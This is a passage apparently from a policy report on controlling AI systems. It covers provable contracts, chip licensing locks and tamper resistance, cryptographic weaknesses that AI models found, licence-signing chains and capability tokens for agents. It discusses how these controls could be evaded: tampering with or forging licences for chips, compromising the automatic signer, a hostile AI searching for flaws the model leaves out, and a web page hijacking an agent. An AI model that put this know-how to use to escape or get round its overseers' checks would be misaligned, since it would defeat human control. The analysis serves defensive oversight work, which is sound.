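The idea builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program arrives with a proof that it meets a specification, which is a rule written in mathematical language. Suppose the rule for a hospital pump is that it must never deliver more than 10 millilitres of a drug an hour. The pump's program calculates a rate, x. If x is greater than 10, the program sets the pump to 10; otherwise, it sets the pump to x. The proof has one case for each branch:

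- If x is greater than 10, the pump runs at 10, which is within the limit.
- Otherwise, x is at most 10 and the pump runs at x, which is also within the limit.

The proof covers every possible value of x, which testing could not do. If someone changed the program's cap to 100, the first case would no longer hold and the pump would reject the program, even if the change had a valid signature from the hospital.

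Finding a proof can require an enormous search, but checking one is mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is only about 300 lines of code. People could examine a program that short very thoroughly, then use it to check proofs far too long for anyone to read.

A provable contract extends the method from programs to actions. It is software that runs on secure hardware or a blockchain and controls something such as a bank account, a drone or an AI chip. An AI system submits a proposed action with a proof that the action obeys the contract's rules, and the contract carries out the action only if it can verify the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose higher-level contracts to govern changes to the rules, for instance by requiring a vote.

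The company whose agent pays suppliers might cap total monthly payments and forbid the agent from paying any supplier whose account number it had changed. These rules would stop both the 50 small payments and the two-step fraud described earlier. An ordinary gateway that records past actions could enforce both rules without proofs. Proofs become valuable when a rule has to hold for everything a program might do in future, as in the pump example.

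These checks appeal mainly because a proof stays reliable even when the AI system is cleverer than its supervisors, since a system that could deceive a reviewer still can't construct a valid proof of a false statement. Contracts can also apply where the harm would occur. Omohundro accepts that people may run small, powerful models on consumer hardware, where a regulator could hardly control them. But models do most of their harm by acting on the world, and a laboratory machine that required a proof would require it wherever the model was running.

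Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that safety requires proof. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. From this and the fact that a computer has a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI system may find.

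The argument gives a good reason to want proofs but doesn't show that engineers can get them. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could write out a proof that checked them one at a time. Short proofs are possible for systems that engineers designed with proof in mind, but today's AI models were not designed that way.

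Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to be too messy to verify, and would use them to discover methods that ordinary, provable software could then carry out. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reports progress on vericoding, in which a person writes the specification and an AI system writes both the program and the proof. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

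In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) doubts that such software could compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing programs, also considers even a model with a few billion weights far too large to verify usefully. Omohundro's workaround for the second problem is reasonable. It leaves the model unverified and places the contract between the model and whatever it acts on, so the proof has to cover only the proposed action.

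### Where the proof meets the world

A proof applies to a mathematical description, and the description can be wrong. The pump proof assumed that x was an ordinary number, but computers also have a special value called "not a number". The comparison "is x greater than 10?" is false for this value, so the program passes it to the pump, whose response depends on its electronics. The same value let a payment through an early version of ScopeGate. Hatfield-Dodds warns about this kind of mismatch, since computer arithmetic only approximates the real numbers that mathematicians reason about.

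An engineer could fix that error by using a more accurate description of computer arithmetic. Physical devices are harder to describe completely. A drone might carry a proof that it will never fly above 100 metres according to its altimeter, and still climb to 300 if someone tampers with the altimeter. Even the chip that checks the proof could have a hidden flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which someone adds a tiny capacitor to a chip's design. The capacitor charges a little each time the chip runs a certain rare instruction, and eventually opens a back door that appears nowhere in the chip's logical description.

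Omohundro proposes proofs that take physical weaknesses into account. Some memory chips are vulnerable to "Row Hammer" attacks, in which repeatedly reading certain locations flips bits in neighbouring ones. A program proved correct on the assumption that memory keeps its contents could fail on such a chip. Omohundro would have AI systems write programs that provably never access memory in the patterns that cause this. Engineers similarly calculate a bridge's loads from a simplified model and allow a margin for error.

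This works for weaknesses that engineers know about. Nobody could have included Row Hammer in a proof before discovering it, and a hostile AI system would be looking for the next such effect. A margin for error is less reassuring against an enemy than against the weather, because an enemy can search for conditions missing from the model. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list trustworthy sensors and provable detection of tampering among the unsolved problems.

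Proofs are most convincing where the whole problem is digital and the designers control all of it, as with a contract that limits payments from an account. A proof that a drone will never injure anybody is less convincing, because it depends on the wind, the battery, the sensors and the people below.

### Who writes the rule?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that demanding a proof of safety leaves the original problem unsolved, because the designer still has to persuade people that the proof's description matches the world and that its rule captures what they mean by safety. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on working out what could go wrong and why.

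DNA synthesis is the hardest case for these checks. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI system for biochemical design should not synthesise anything unless it was provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replied that proving this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet understand much of the genetic material already in the human body.

A more modest rule avoids this difficulty. A biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. Engineers could write that rule today, and a proof that the machine always obeys the list would help guard against an AI system that tried to order something else. But safety would again depend on the board approving only safe sequences. A strand 300 units long has about 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences, too many to approve in advance, so almost anything new, including a new vaccine,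 would have to wait for the board.

A program can follow a simple security rule and still let in the wrong person. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. A program proven to meet this specification would have rejected the bank's secret password, provided the specification defined which credentials were valid. It would still admit a thief who had talked an employee into revealing a valid one.

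Omohundro argues that provable contracts can enforce "any constraint that can be precisely stated". That is probably right, but stating the constraint precisely is most of the difficulty. To make this easier, Omohundro suggests using AI to translate manuals and textbooks into formal rules, though translation can't supply a rule that the manual lacks. The formal version is also typically four to ten times as long as the original, so a 50-page safety manual would become 200 to 500 pages of logic, and someone would have to confirm that it still meant the same thing.

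AI systems have become much better at the other half of the task, finding and writing proofs. In a task easier than vericoding, people write the program and the AI system only has to prove that the program meets its specification. Tegmark also reports that the success rate on this easier task rose from 68% to 96% within a year. Proofs about large programs may soon be cheap enough for everyday use. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £22 million on eight projects to test this on widely used software and hardware, according to its *Safeguarded AI*.

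But even a better prover needs an exact statement to prove. Mathematicians could state Fermat's Last Theorem in one line centuries before anyone proved it: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. No such line exists for "this code will not harm anyone". It would have to cover every computer the code might reach, including flaws nobody has found, and take account of who was using the code and why. Someone could use a program that provably encrypts every file it is given to protect a doctor's laptop or to hold a hospital to ransom, and the same proof would be valid in both cases.

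## How much hardware could be covered, and how well would it resist tampering?

A licensing lock restrains only the chips that have one, and manufacturers have already sold many that don't. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s. Probably 12 to 16 million H100s' worth was installed and running. Epoch AI estimates that the total sold tripled during 2025, and in May 2026 it expected two- to threefold growth that year, which would bring the total to 40 to 60 million by the end of 2026. These numbers are approximate because chip companies seldom publish exact sales, and most of the ranges in *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of such estimates, span a factor of about two.

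### How fast locked chips would take over

AI chip sales shift quickly to each new generation. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By January 2026, it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. But older chips keep working for several years after sales stop, so newer chips overtake them mainly by adding far more computing power.

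Suppose that from year zero every new AI chip has a lock, and that owners keep all their old chips running. If total computing power starts at 1 and grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches gᵗ after t years, of which 1 is still unlocked. Locks therefore cover a share of 1 − 1/gᵗ. If the total doubles every year, for example, locks cover 75% after two years, because three of the four units are new.

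| Yearly growth in total computing power | Covered after 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 6 years, if a tenth of new computing power has no lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 89% | 99% | 99.9% | 90% |
| Doubles | 75% | 94% | 98% | 89% |
| Grows by 50% | 56% | 80% | 91% | 82% |
| Grows by 20% | 31% | 52% | 67% | 60% |

The top two rows match the range that Epoch AI expected for 2026, but growth could well be slower by the time locked chips go on sale. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI did not consider rapid growth guaranteed after 2026. The slower the growth, the more coverage depends on how quickly owners scrap old chips. If they scrapped 15% of the remaining old chips each year while the total grew by 20%, coverage after six years would be 87% instead of 67%. If the total tripled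 each year, scrapping old chips would hardly change coverage.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers need one to four years to change their designs, so a company that started in December 2026 would reach year zero, when it ships its first locked chips, between late 2027 and late 2030. If the total stood at 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and doubled every year, there would be 80 million unlocked by late 2027 and 640 million by late 2030.

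Locks could cover almost all computing power and still leave many chips unlocked. If the stock of unlocked chips started at the equivalent of 80 million H100s, total computing power tripled every year for six years, and every new chip had a lock, locks would cover 99.9% of computing power. The original unlocked chips would still be enough for 800 clusters of 100,000 H100s, the scale on which frontier developers trained models in 2025.

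How much this matters depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. If the aim is to control the most advanced training, old chips lose their importance within about three or four years, because that training moves to newer hardware. If the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, old chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve. At the rate Aguirre cited for image recognition, a factor of 2.5 each year, 100,000 old chips could after six years do what would take about 24 million of them today.

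A regulator could try to bring old chips into the scheme in two ways, though both would work best on owners who were already willing to cooperate. New firmware is the quickest, but the owner has to install it, and an owner who planned to evade the lock would not. Petrie and Aarne also consider attaching a separate device to existing machines, either in a spare slot or in place of the network card, but an owner could more easily disconnect it from the chip it is meant to control.

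### Chips outside the scheme

Epoch AI's database covers the chips of five large designers. Four of them (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) are American, so a United States regulator could order them to build locks into new designs. It has no such power over the fifth, Huawei. Epoch AI (2026) attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers because it found no evidence of significant sales abroad.

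Many American chips are already in China. By Epoch AI's estimates, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market accounted for about 20% of its sales of that generation through late 2023, and about 13% from February 2024 to April 2025. Export law can set conditions on future sales, but an American regulator can't make the owners of chips already in China install new firmware.

If a tenth of new computing power comes from manufacturers that don't fit locks, coverage never rises above 90%, however long the regulator waits (last column of the table). The unlocked share might also grow in response to the scheme, because a buyer who fears a foreign off-switch has a good reason to choose a chip without one. Near-complete coverage would probably need an agreement between at least the United States and China.

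The estimates exclude ordinary consumer hardware. O'Gara and colleagues cite a finding that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 (0.00025%) of all chips produced as of 2023. They see this as an advantage, since rules for so few chips would hardly affect the rest of the economy. But some other chips can also do AI work. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming processors and connected them to train AI models, in breach of the company's terms.

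Running a small model takes much less hardware than training one. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. The laptop has to read all the weights once for each token it produces, so if its memory can deliver 100 gigabytes a second, it can write about 25 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Such a model is far less capable than the best ones, but it can draft a convincing fraudulent email or write a short program, and its owner needs neither a licence nor a network connection. A lock on data-centre chips could affect this use only by preventing someone from training the model.

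### What it would cost to break a lock

Petrie's embedded off-switch is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The design fails only if someone can unlock chips by the thousand at a price they are willing to pay, so an attacker who spent a year unlocking one chip in a laboratory would not defeat its purpose.

The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project outside any government, with a billion dollars and considerable expertise in hardware. To unlock 10,000 chips, it could spend an average of $100,000 on each, including the cost of working out the attack. If that research cost $400 million, $60,000 per chip would remain for repeating the attack.

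If attackers could exploit a flaw just by running a program, they could reuse it with almost no extra effort, so unlocking 10,000 chips would be about as easy as unlocking one. Petrie's thousands of security blocks are meant to force attackers to do delicate physical work on every chip. If attackers had to disable every block, and could do so without damaging the surrounding circuits 99.9% of the time, they would succeed on 37% of chips with 1,000 blocks but only about one in 22,000 chips with 10,000 blocks. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where a defender has to win every time and an attacker only once.

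Nobody has built a chip with these blocks, so the 99.9% is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent, and a design flaw that weakened every block in the same way would make the attack much easier. Researchers with physical access have defeated some secure hardware.

Petrie's more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that has the chips and is openly trying to unlock them. A state could spend far more than $100,000 per chip. It might also be involved in designing or manufacturing the chips, or know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against such attackers among the unsolved research problems.

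The protection a chip needs depends largely on whether its owner would have to keep tampering secret. Petrie and Aarne distinguish a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows that someone has opened it, from a tamper-responsive one, which permanently disables the chip before an intruder can get round the lock. A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough to deter a company that fears inspectors, but it wouldn't deter a government that had already expelled them, so chips in that country would need tamper-responsive enclosures. False alarms from these enclosures would also disable honest owners' chips. If one enclosure in 1,000 gave a false alarm each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them annually.

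A state that helped make the chips could alter some before they left the factory. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips to compare them with it. If 1% of the chips had been altered, inspectors who examined 300 would have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If only 10,000 out of 10 million had been altered (0.1%), they would need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. They would also have to notice the alteration in a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

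A state has less reason to attack anyone else's chips if it can make enough good ones of its own. If it can't, forging licences would be far cheaper than cutting into chips, because it takes no physical work.

### Problems that people believe are hard

The security of a digital signature depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. For RSA, the problem is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given number. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, and finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes only a little longer. With a 617-digit number, the usual size today, no publicly known method is practical on existing computers. But nobody has proved that a practical method doesn't exist.

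The same is true of elliptic-curve signatures such as ECDSA, which rely on a different problem. As Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, cryptographers can prove for many schemes that an efficient attack would also efficiently solve a particular mathematical problem. The difficulty of that problem remains an open question.

AI systems have begun to test these beliefs. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with researchers from the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys, a size no longer considered safe. The Russian news report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) describes both. Some systems add fixed data to a message before signing it, to make forgery harder. The first weakness is that this protection fails if an attacker controls about half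 or more of what the system signs. In a test, forging a signature took less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to find the key's prime factors, so a signature scheme can fail even when the mathematical problem behind it is still hard.

The second weakness reduces the work needed to break many keys of the same size together. After the first, each additional 1,024-bit key takes about a thirtieth of the work it would with earlier methods. This matters for chip licensing because Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, so that losing one key would expose only one batch. That would give much less protection if attackers could share most of the work between keys. Neither result threatens RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more, and Petrie's main design doesn't use RSA.

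A less specific warning in December may be more serious for that design. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which NIST chose to resist quantum computers. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms or publish their methods.

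In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, the most common size, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Valsorda notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA), in its new guidance, tells operators to look for systems that use those curves but still accepts larger curves and RSA as temporary substitutes. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curves and RSA. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the new guidance describes none of the listed algorithms as broken. The companies' statement establishes that the weaknesses are real, but not which reading is right.

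If Valsorda is right and a manufacturer had already built Petrie's ECDSA blocks with a 256-bit curve, an attacker with enough computing power might be able to work out the authoriser's private key from the public key. The attacker could then sign licences for any chip that used that key, however well the chip was physically protected.

### Why a chip can't easily change its algorithm

On an ordinary server, the owner can replace a weak algorithm by installing new software and certificates. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. Chips with the public key wired into them can't be updated this way. Petrie chose fixed wiring so that nobody could substitute another key, by accident or on purpose, but this also prevents the manufacturer from replacing the key.

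In a statement quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the NSA warns that algorithms in hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", and that poor choices at purchase could lead to costly replacement.

Replacing the key would not be enough anyway, because a new algorithm needs a different circuit. The NSA's current standards require ML-DSA-87 for signatures, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. An ML-DSA-87 public key is 2,592 bytes long. Storing it at one transistor per bit would take about half of the 40,000 transistors that Petrie allows for a whole security block. Each signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common form of ECDSA, so one set of licences for a chip with 10,000 blocks would grow from 640 kilobytes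 to 46 megabytes.

A manufacturer could design the lock so that its algorithm can be replaced later. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* summarises a checklist in which the NSA recommends systems with enough processing power and memory to accept new algorithms. A tiny fixed circuit repeated thousands of times lacks both. A programmable lock would have them, but anyone able to update it could also remove it. To prevent unauthorised changes, the chip would have to check a signature on each update, and the algorithm for that check would also need to be fixed somewhere.

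Building a spare public key and algorithm into a chip helps only if the chip uses both correctly. A chip that accepts a licence signed under either the old algorithm or the new one is as weak as the weaker of the two. Hurst makes the same point about certificates, noting that a computer that trusts a new root key remains exposed while it still trusts a broken old one. A chip that requires both signatures stays locked if one algorithm fails. Petrie's proposal to mix several kinds of security block on one chip achieves much the same thing, though after a failure an attacker would have fewer working blocks to defeat.

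Choosing a second algorithm is also difficult. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how a researcher used the company's model Mythos Preview to find an attack that halved the effective key size of HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme NIST was then considering. According to *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards*, from the newsletter qtonicquantum, HAWK had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Its designers had known of the attack for weeks and withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after Anthropic published.

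HAWK was only a candidate, while ML-DSA is an adopted standard. But ML-DSA relies on a family of mathematical problems called structured lattices, and Anthropic said on 30 November that its long-term confidence in them had fallen. Independent reviewers judged that the new attack fell far short of breaking the standards. In The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, the computer scientist Steven Murdoch warned that post-quantum encryption has no obvious replacement if lattices prove insecure. For signatures, NIST has also standardised an alternative built from hash functions alone, but its signatures are even longer. The shortest are nearly 8 kilobytes.

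Suppose a manufacturer ships chips with a single fixed algorithm, total computing power triples each year, and somebody breaks the algorithm after four years. Coverage would fall from 99% to zero as soon as forged licences became cheap. The manufacturer would need another one to four years to redesign the lock, and would then have to start again with at least 81 times as much unlocked computing power as the first time.

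## Who would issue keys to processes that act faster than people can?

Even if a lock's cryptography lasts, someone has to sign the licences. A locked chip might need a new licence twice a day, and AgentCap's capabilities for AI agents expire after 30 seconds. No official could sign at that pace, so a regulator would have to delegate signing down a chain. Each party would sign permissions for the one below, and software would do nearly all the signing at the bottom.

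### From the root key to the chip

No published design sets out the whole chain. The version below combines the way certificates normally work with Tegmark and Omohundro's tiered supply, in which a regulator issues tokens to a project to distribute among its machines. The intervals are illustrative.

| Key holder | What it may sign | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Root authority | Certificates that name regulators and limit their powers | Every few years |
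| Regulator | Certificates that let a company license a stated number of chips | Every few months |
| Company | Budgets for its data centres, and capabilities for its AI agents | Weekly or daily |
| Data centre | Licences for individual chips, within its budget | Twice a day |
| Chip | Attestations of the work it has done, but no permissions | With each request |
| AI agent | Narrower capabilities for other agents that it starts | Every few seconds |

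Each party can pass on only the authority it has received. A company authorised to license 10,000 chips can't allow one of its data centres to license 20,000. A chip that received the whole chain of certificates with its licence could check this, starting from the root key in its circuit.

However, the chip can't check totals. Suppose the company gives two data centres budgets of 8,000 chips each. Both budgets are below the 10,000 limit, so both chains look valid, although together they allow 16,000. Somebody has to track the total, and a company that wants more computing power has a reason to undercount. A regulator that distrusted the company would probably have to sign the chip licences itself.

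Another difficulty with Petrie's embedded off-switch is that its root key would be in use all day. Each security block checks its licence directly against the public key wired into the circuit, so the matching private key must sign every licence. Organisations that issue certificates for websites normally keep their root keys offline and use lesser keys for everyday work. A block could instead check two signatures, one on a certificate for a lesser key and one on the licence. But it would need memory for the lesser key, and because it has no clock, it couldn't tell when the certificate had expired.

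### Two billion licences a day

Petrie's example has a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day. That comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. (Petrie gives a five-year total of 36 trillion, but these figures multiply to 3.65 trillion. The error does no harm to the design, since fewer licences make a repeated nonce even less likely, about 1 in 10²⁶.)

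Computers could issue licences fast enough. *Don't Trust the Cloud, Verify* measured 5 milliseconds per RSA signature, and at that speed about 116 processors would be enough. If the signatures were 64-byte ECDSA ones, they would add up to only 1.5 megabytes a second. Sudden peaks would be harder to handle. Each block has an allowance of zero when it powers on, so a data centre with 100,000 chips that restarted after a power cut would need 100 million licences at once. A signer built for the average load would take 72 minutes to supply them, even if it served no other customer.

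People couldn't keep up with the requests. Even if each chip combined its blocks' nonces into one request, there would be 2 million requests a day. Spending a minute on each would take about 4,200 reviewers working eight hours a day. They would also learn very little, because a request contains hardly more than random numbers, a serial number and perhaps an attestation.

A person can sensibly make decisions about larger units, such as data centres. If the million chips were in 50 data centres, a regulator could review each one every month and approve a rule for it, such as "license any chip on this list until the 31st, provided its last attestation shows it is still in this building". Software would then apply these rules 2 billion times a day in total.

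### A slow decision and a fast check

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes this division of labour in detail for AI agents already in service. People decide once per period whether an agent may run and how much computing it may use. The result is a signed licence that specifies the model, a budget, start and end dates, and a policy. From then on the chip enforces the licence by itself, as in other offline licensing schemes.

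The agent therefore keeps working at the same speed through a network failure during the period or a month of public argument about the next licence. The budget has to be in units the machine can count, such as operations, tokens, running time or tool calls.

For the slow decision, Chandra and colleagues propose a kind of vote among the people the agent affects. Each person receives an amount of a special currency and can spend it for or against the agent. The mechanism adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the sum:

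support = (√x₁ + √x₂ + …)²

In their example, five supporters spend 4 units each, which gives (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. One objector spends 36 units, which gives 6² = 36. The supporters win because there are more of them, even though they spent only 20 units in total.

The agent runs only if support reaches a minimum, exceeds opposition by a set margin, and an outside body has certified the agent as safe. The margin for starting an agent can be higher than the margin for keeping it running, so that a small change in opinion doesn't switch it on and off. A larger margin of support also buys a larger budget, up to a ceiling:

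budget = the smaller of (computing that the net support buys, safety ceiling)

The safety evaluators set the ceiling, and popularity cannot raise it. In Chandra and colleagues' design, a flexHEG device would enforce it on the chip.

The formula works only if each voter is a separate person. If the objector could pose as nine people who spent 4 units each, opposition would rise from 36 to (9 × 2)² = 324, and the agent would stop. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents this. They also restrict their proposal to agents that serve an identifiable community and whose mistakes people can mostly reverse, such as one that allocates a city's electricity. They exclude weapons and general-purpose chatbots.

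*Resourced Authority* is a mathematical model. A regulator could adopt its two speeds without its voting scheme and make the slow decision in the ordinary way. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the real authority, so even a unanimous vote would have no effect if the key holder ignored it.

The size of the budget determines how much can go wrong before anyone reconsiders. Suppose an agent has a budget of a million tool calls for the month. At ten calls a second, someone who hijacked it at the start of the month could use them all in about 28 hours. Limiting calls per hour would help. So would issuing smaller budgets more often, although people would then have to make more decisions.

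### Why not ask a person each time?

Omohundro argues against having people approve an AI system's individual actions, because people think too slowly and take in too little information to control a complex system, and can be bribed or manipulated. Omohundro instead proposes "Humans-Define-the-Loop", in which people write the rules beforehand and software enforces them. The software would be the provable contracts described earlier.

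Identity specialists have reached part of this conclusion from experience with office software. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns of consent fatigue. It compares this to an attack in which criminals send a victim repeated login prompts until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. If every tool call needed approval, an agent that made one every ten seconds would ask for 2,880 approvals in an eight-hour day. Most users would soon click "allow" without reading, and a record of those clicks would no longer be evidence that a person had made a decision.

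This is a good argument against asking a person to approve every action, but a person can still approve the few that matter most, especially if the agent can prepare them without completing them. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a flight overnight, holds the fare, and sends the customer the airline, times and total price. The customer approves the purchase by phone the next morning. That delay does almost no harm, but it would do a great deal if the agent were trying to block a cyberattack, so that agent would need its permission in advance.

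A person can also approve several steps at once. NIST mentions that AI companies are working on "flight plans", which a user accepts before the agent starts. The user then reads one plan instead of hundreds of requests, but has to judge steps that the agent may not reach for hours.

### The signer as a target

Automating the signatures creates a new danger because an attacker who controls the signer can license every chip, not just one whose lock they have broken. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in hardware security modules. These protect a key from copying in the same way as Sambrook and Sovio's keystore, but offer less protection against an intruder who takes over the software that sends requests to the modules.

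If such an intruder added a smuggled cluster of 10,000 chips to the approved list, the signer could license every block in the cluster in about seven minutes, at 23,000 licences a second. An official might have noticed that the cluster's address was an empty field, but the software would check only whether the chips were on the list.

Petrie also suggests quorum signing, in which several independent parties must cooperate to produce a licence. At this speed the parties would have to be programs. If all five members of a quorum ran the same program, a flaw that made one approve a bad request would make them all approve it. Five separately written programs would be safer, but they would sometimes disagree about legitimate requests, and chips might stop while engineers found out why.

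People can supervise an automatic signer without approving each licence. They can require a quorum of people to approve any change to its rules, and delay the change by a few days. They can also limit how quickly the number of licensed chips grows. If it could rise by only 0.1% a day without human approval, an intruder could add at most 1,000 chips to a million on the first day. To license more, the intruder would have to take licences away from honest owners, who would complain.

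Random checks would help find faulty rules. Suppose a bad rule wrongly approved 0.1% of the 2 million daily requests. Reviewers who examined 1,000 approvals a day, and could recognise a wrong one, would have a 63% chance of finding at least one on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week. A careful thief who obtained only ten wrong approvals a day would be much harder to catch, because the reviewers would need about 200 days on average to find the first.

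Attackers already target credentials that belong to software. Kovalsky, in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, describes how thieves in August 2025 stole access tokens from Drift, an AI sales agent that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to copy data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky works for a company that sells security products, but the case shows how much a single agent's permissions can expose. Drift's tokens only gave access to data, whereas someone who stole a licence signer's key could create new permissions for as long as chips accepted the key.

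Losing the key could be as serious as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, Petrie's chips would use up their last licences and never work again. Petrie therefore proposes keeping encrypted backups in several distant places, each of which would also need protection from thieves.

### Agents that start other agents

AI agents complicate the chain because they can add to it themselves. An agent with a large task may start several others and give each a part of the work. If it gave them its own credentials, each would have all of its permissions.

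Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose chained tokens, in which each new permission depends on the one before and may only narrow it. In their example, a traveller in Los Angeles wants a holiday in Paris:

1. The traveller signs a token for a coordinating agent called Atlas. It covers a trip for two with a budget of $5,000 and lets Atlas delegate parts of the task.
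2. Atlas signs a token for Skyway, an agent that handles flights. Skyway may search for flights and reserve seats worth up to $1,500, but may not pay for them.
3. Skyway presents its token to an airline's booking service. The service checks the traveller's signature on Atlas's permission, then Atlas's signature on Skyway's, and confirms that Skyway has no powers that Atlas lacked. It can also send Skyway a random string to sign, which a thief with only a copy of the token could not do.
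4. When the traveller has approved the whole plan, Atlas cancels the reservation tokens and issues new ones that allow payment of more precise amounts.

If a malicious web page hijacks Skyway before the fourth step, Skyway can't buy a ticket or book a hotel. The agents' private keys stay in a separate program, the credential wallet, where the language model can't read them. A hijacked model could still send the wallet requests to use a key, but only within the wallet's rules. Subramanian and Sengupta also want the wallet to return the same response to every request it refuses, so that an attacker learns nothing by probing. AgentCap instead returns a reason for each refusal.

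Software can easily confirm that $1,500 is less than $5,000, but it needs data on where the Louvre is to confirm that "a hotel near the Louvre" is narrower than "a hotel in Paris". Subramanian and Sengupta accept that each field would need its own rules for comparing permissions.

Chained tokens have the same problem with totals as the two data centres. If Atlas authorised four agents to spend $1,500 each, every chain would pass the check, even though the four could spend $6,000 together. Atlas could keep count, but it might itself be the hijacked agent. The traveller's bank would be a better place to keep the total, provided every payment went through it.

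### Tracing an action back to a person

The same chain can help investigators. If Skyway reserves the wrong flight, the airline has signed evidence that the traveller authorised Atlas and that Atlas authorised Skyway.

This evidence exists only if agents act under their own names. Many people now give an agent their password, so the website records an ordinary human login. Help Net Security reports that some companies have responded by blocking agents. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, in September 2026, and in October JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents from directly accessing customers' accounts.

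According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, World Bank specialist Marie Eichholtzer has listed what a grant of authority should record, including the person represented, who made the grant, the agent, the permitted acts and their limits, whether the grant is still valid, and whether the agent may delegate further. Government services could keep these records themselves, consult an outside register or accept signed documents. Finland already has a register that online services can consult to check whether one person may act for another.

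A complete chain still doesn't settle who is to blame. Suppose a false review leads Atlas to choose a worse flight that costs $300 more but is within the budget. Every signature is genuine, and the chain leads back to a traveller who never saw the review. The traveller, the company that made Atlas and the reviewer might all bear some responsibility. Existing law offers only partial guidance. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* cites Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer, as saying that credit card regulations currently provide the protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. The law on delegation is extensive, but it was written for human representatives, such as estate agents.

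Tracing also reduces privacy. Subramanian and Sengupta would prefer an airline not to know the purpose of a customer's trip. But an airline that checks Skyway's permission against Atlas's would presumably see that the traveller has $5,000 to spend, which a seller would like to know. People who write internet standards have not settled the question. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what doing so means for the people behind them.

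### Agent identity standards in late 2026

Most organisations working on agent identity are adapting existing standards for people and ordinary software. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing several of the additions.

| Standard or project | What it does | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Gives each running program its own verifiable identity | In use |
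| OAuth 2.0 | Lets an app or agent use part of an account without the password | In use; IETF discussing changes for agents |
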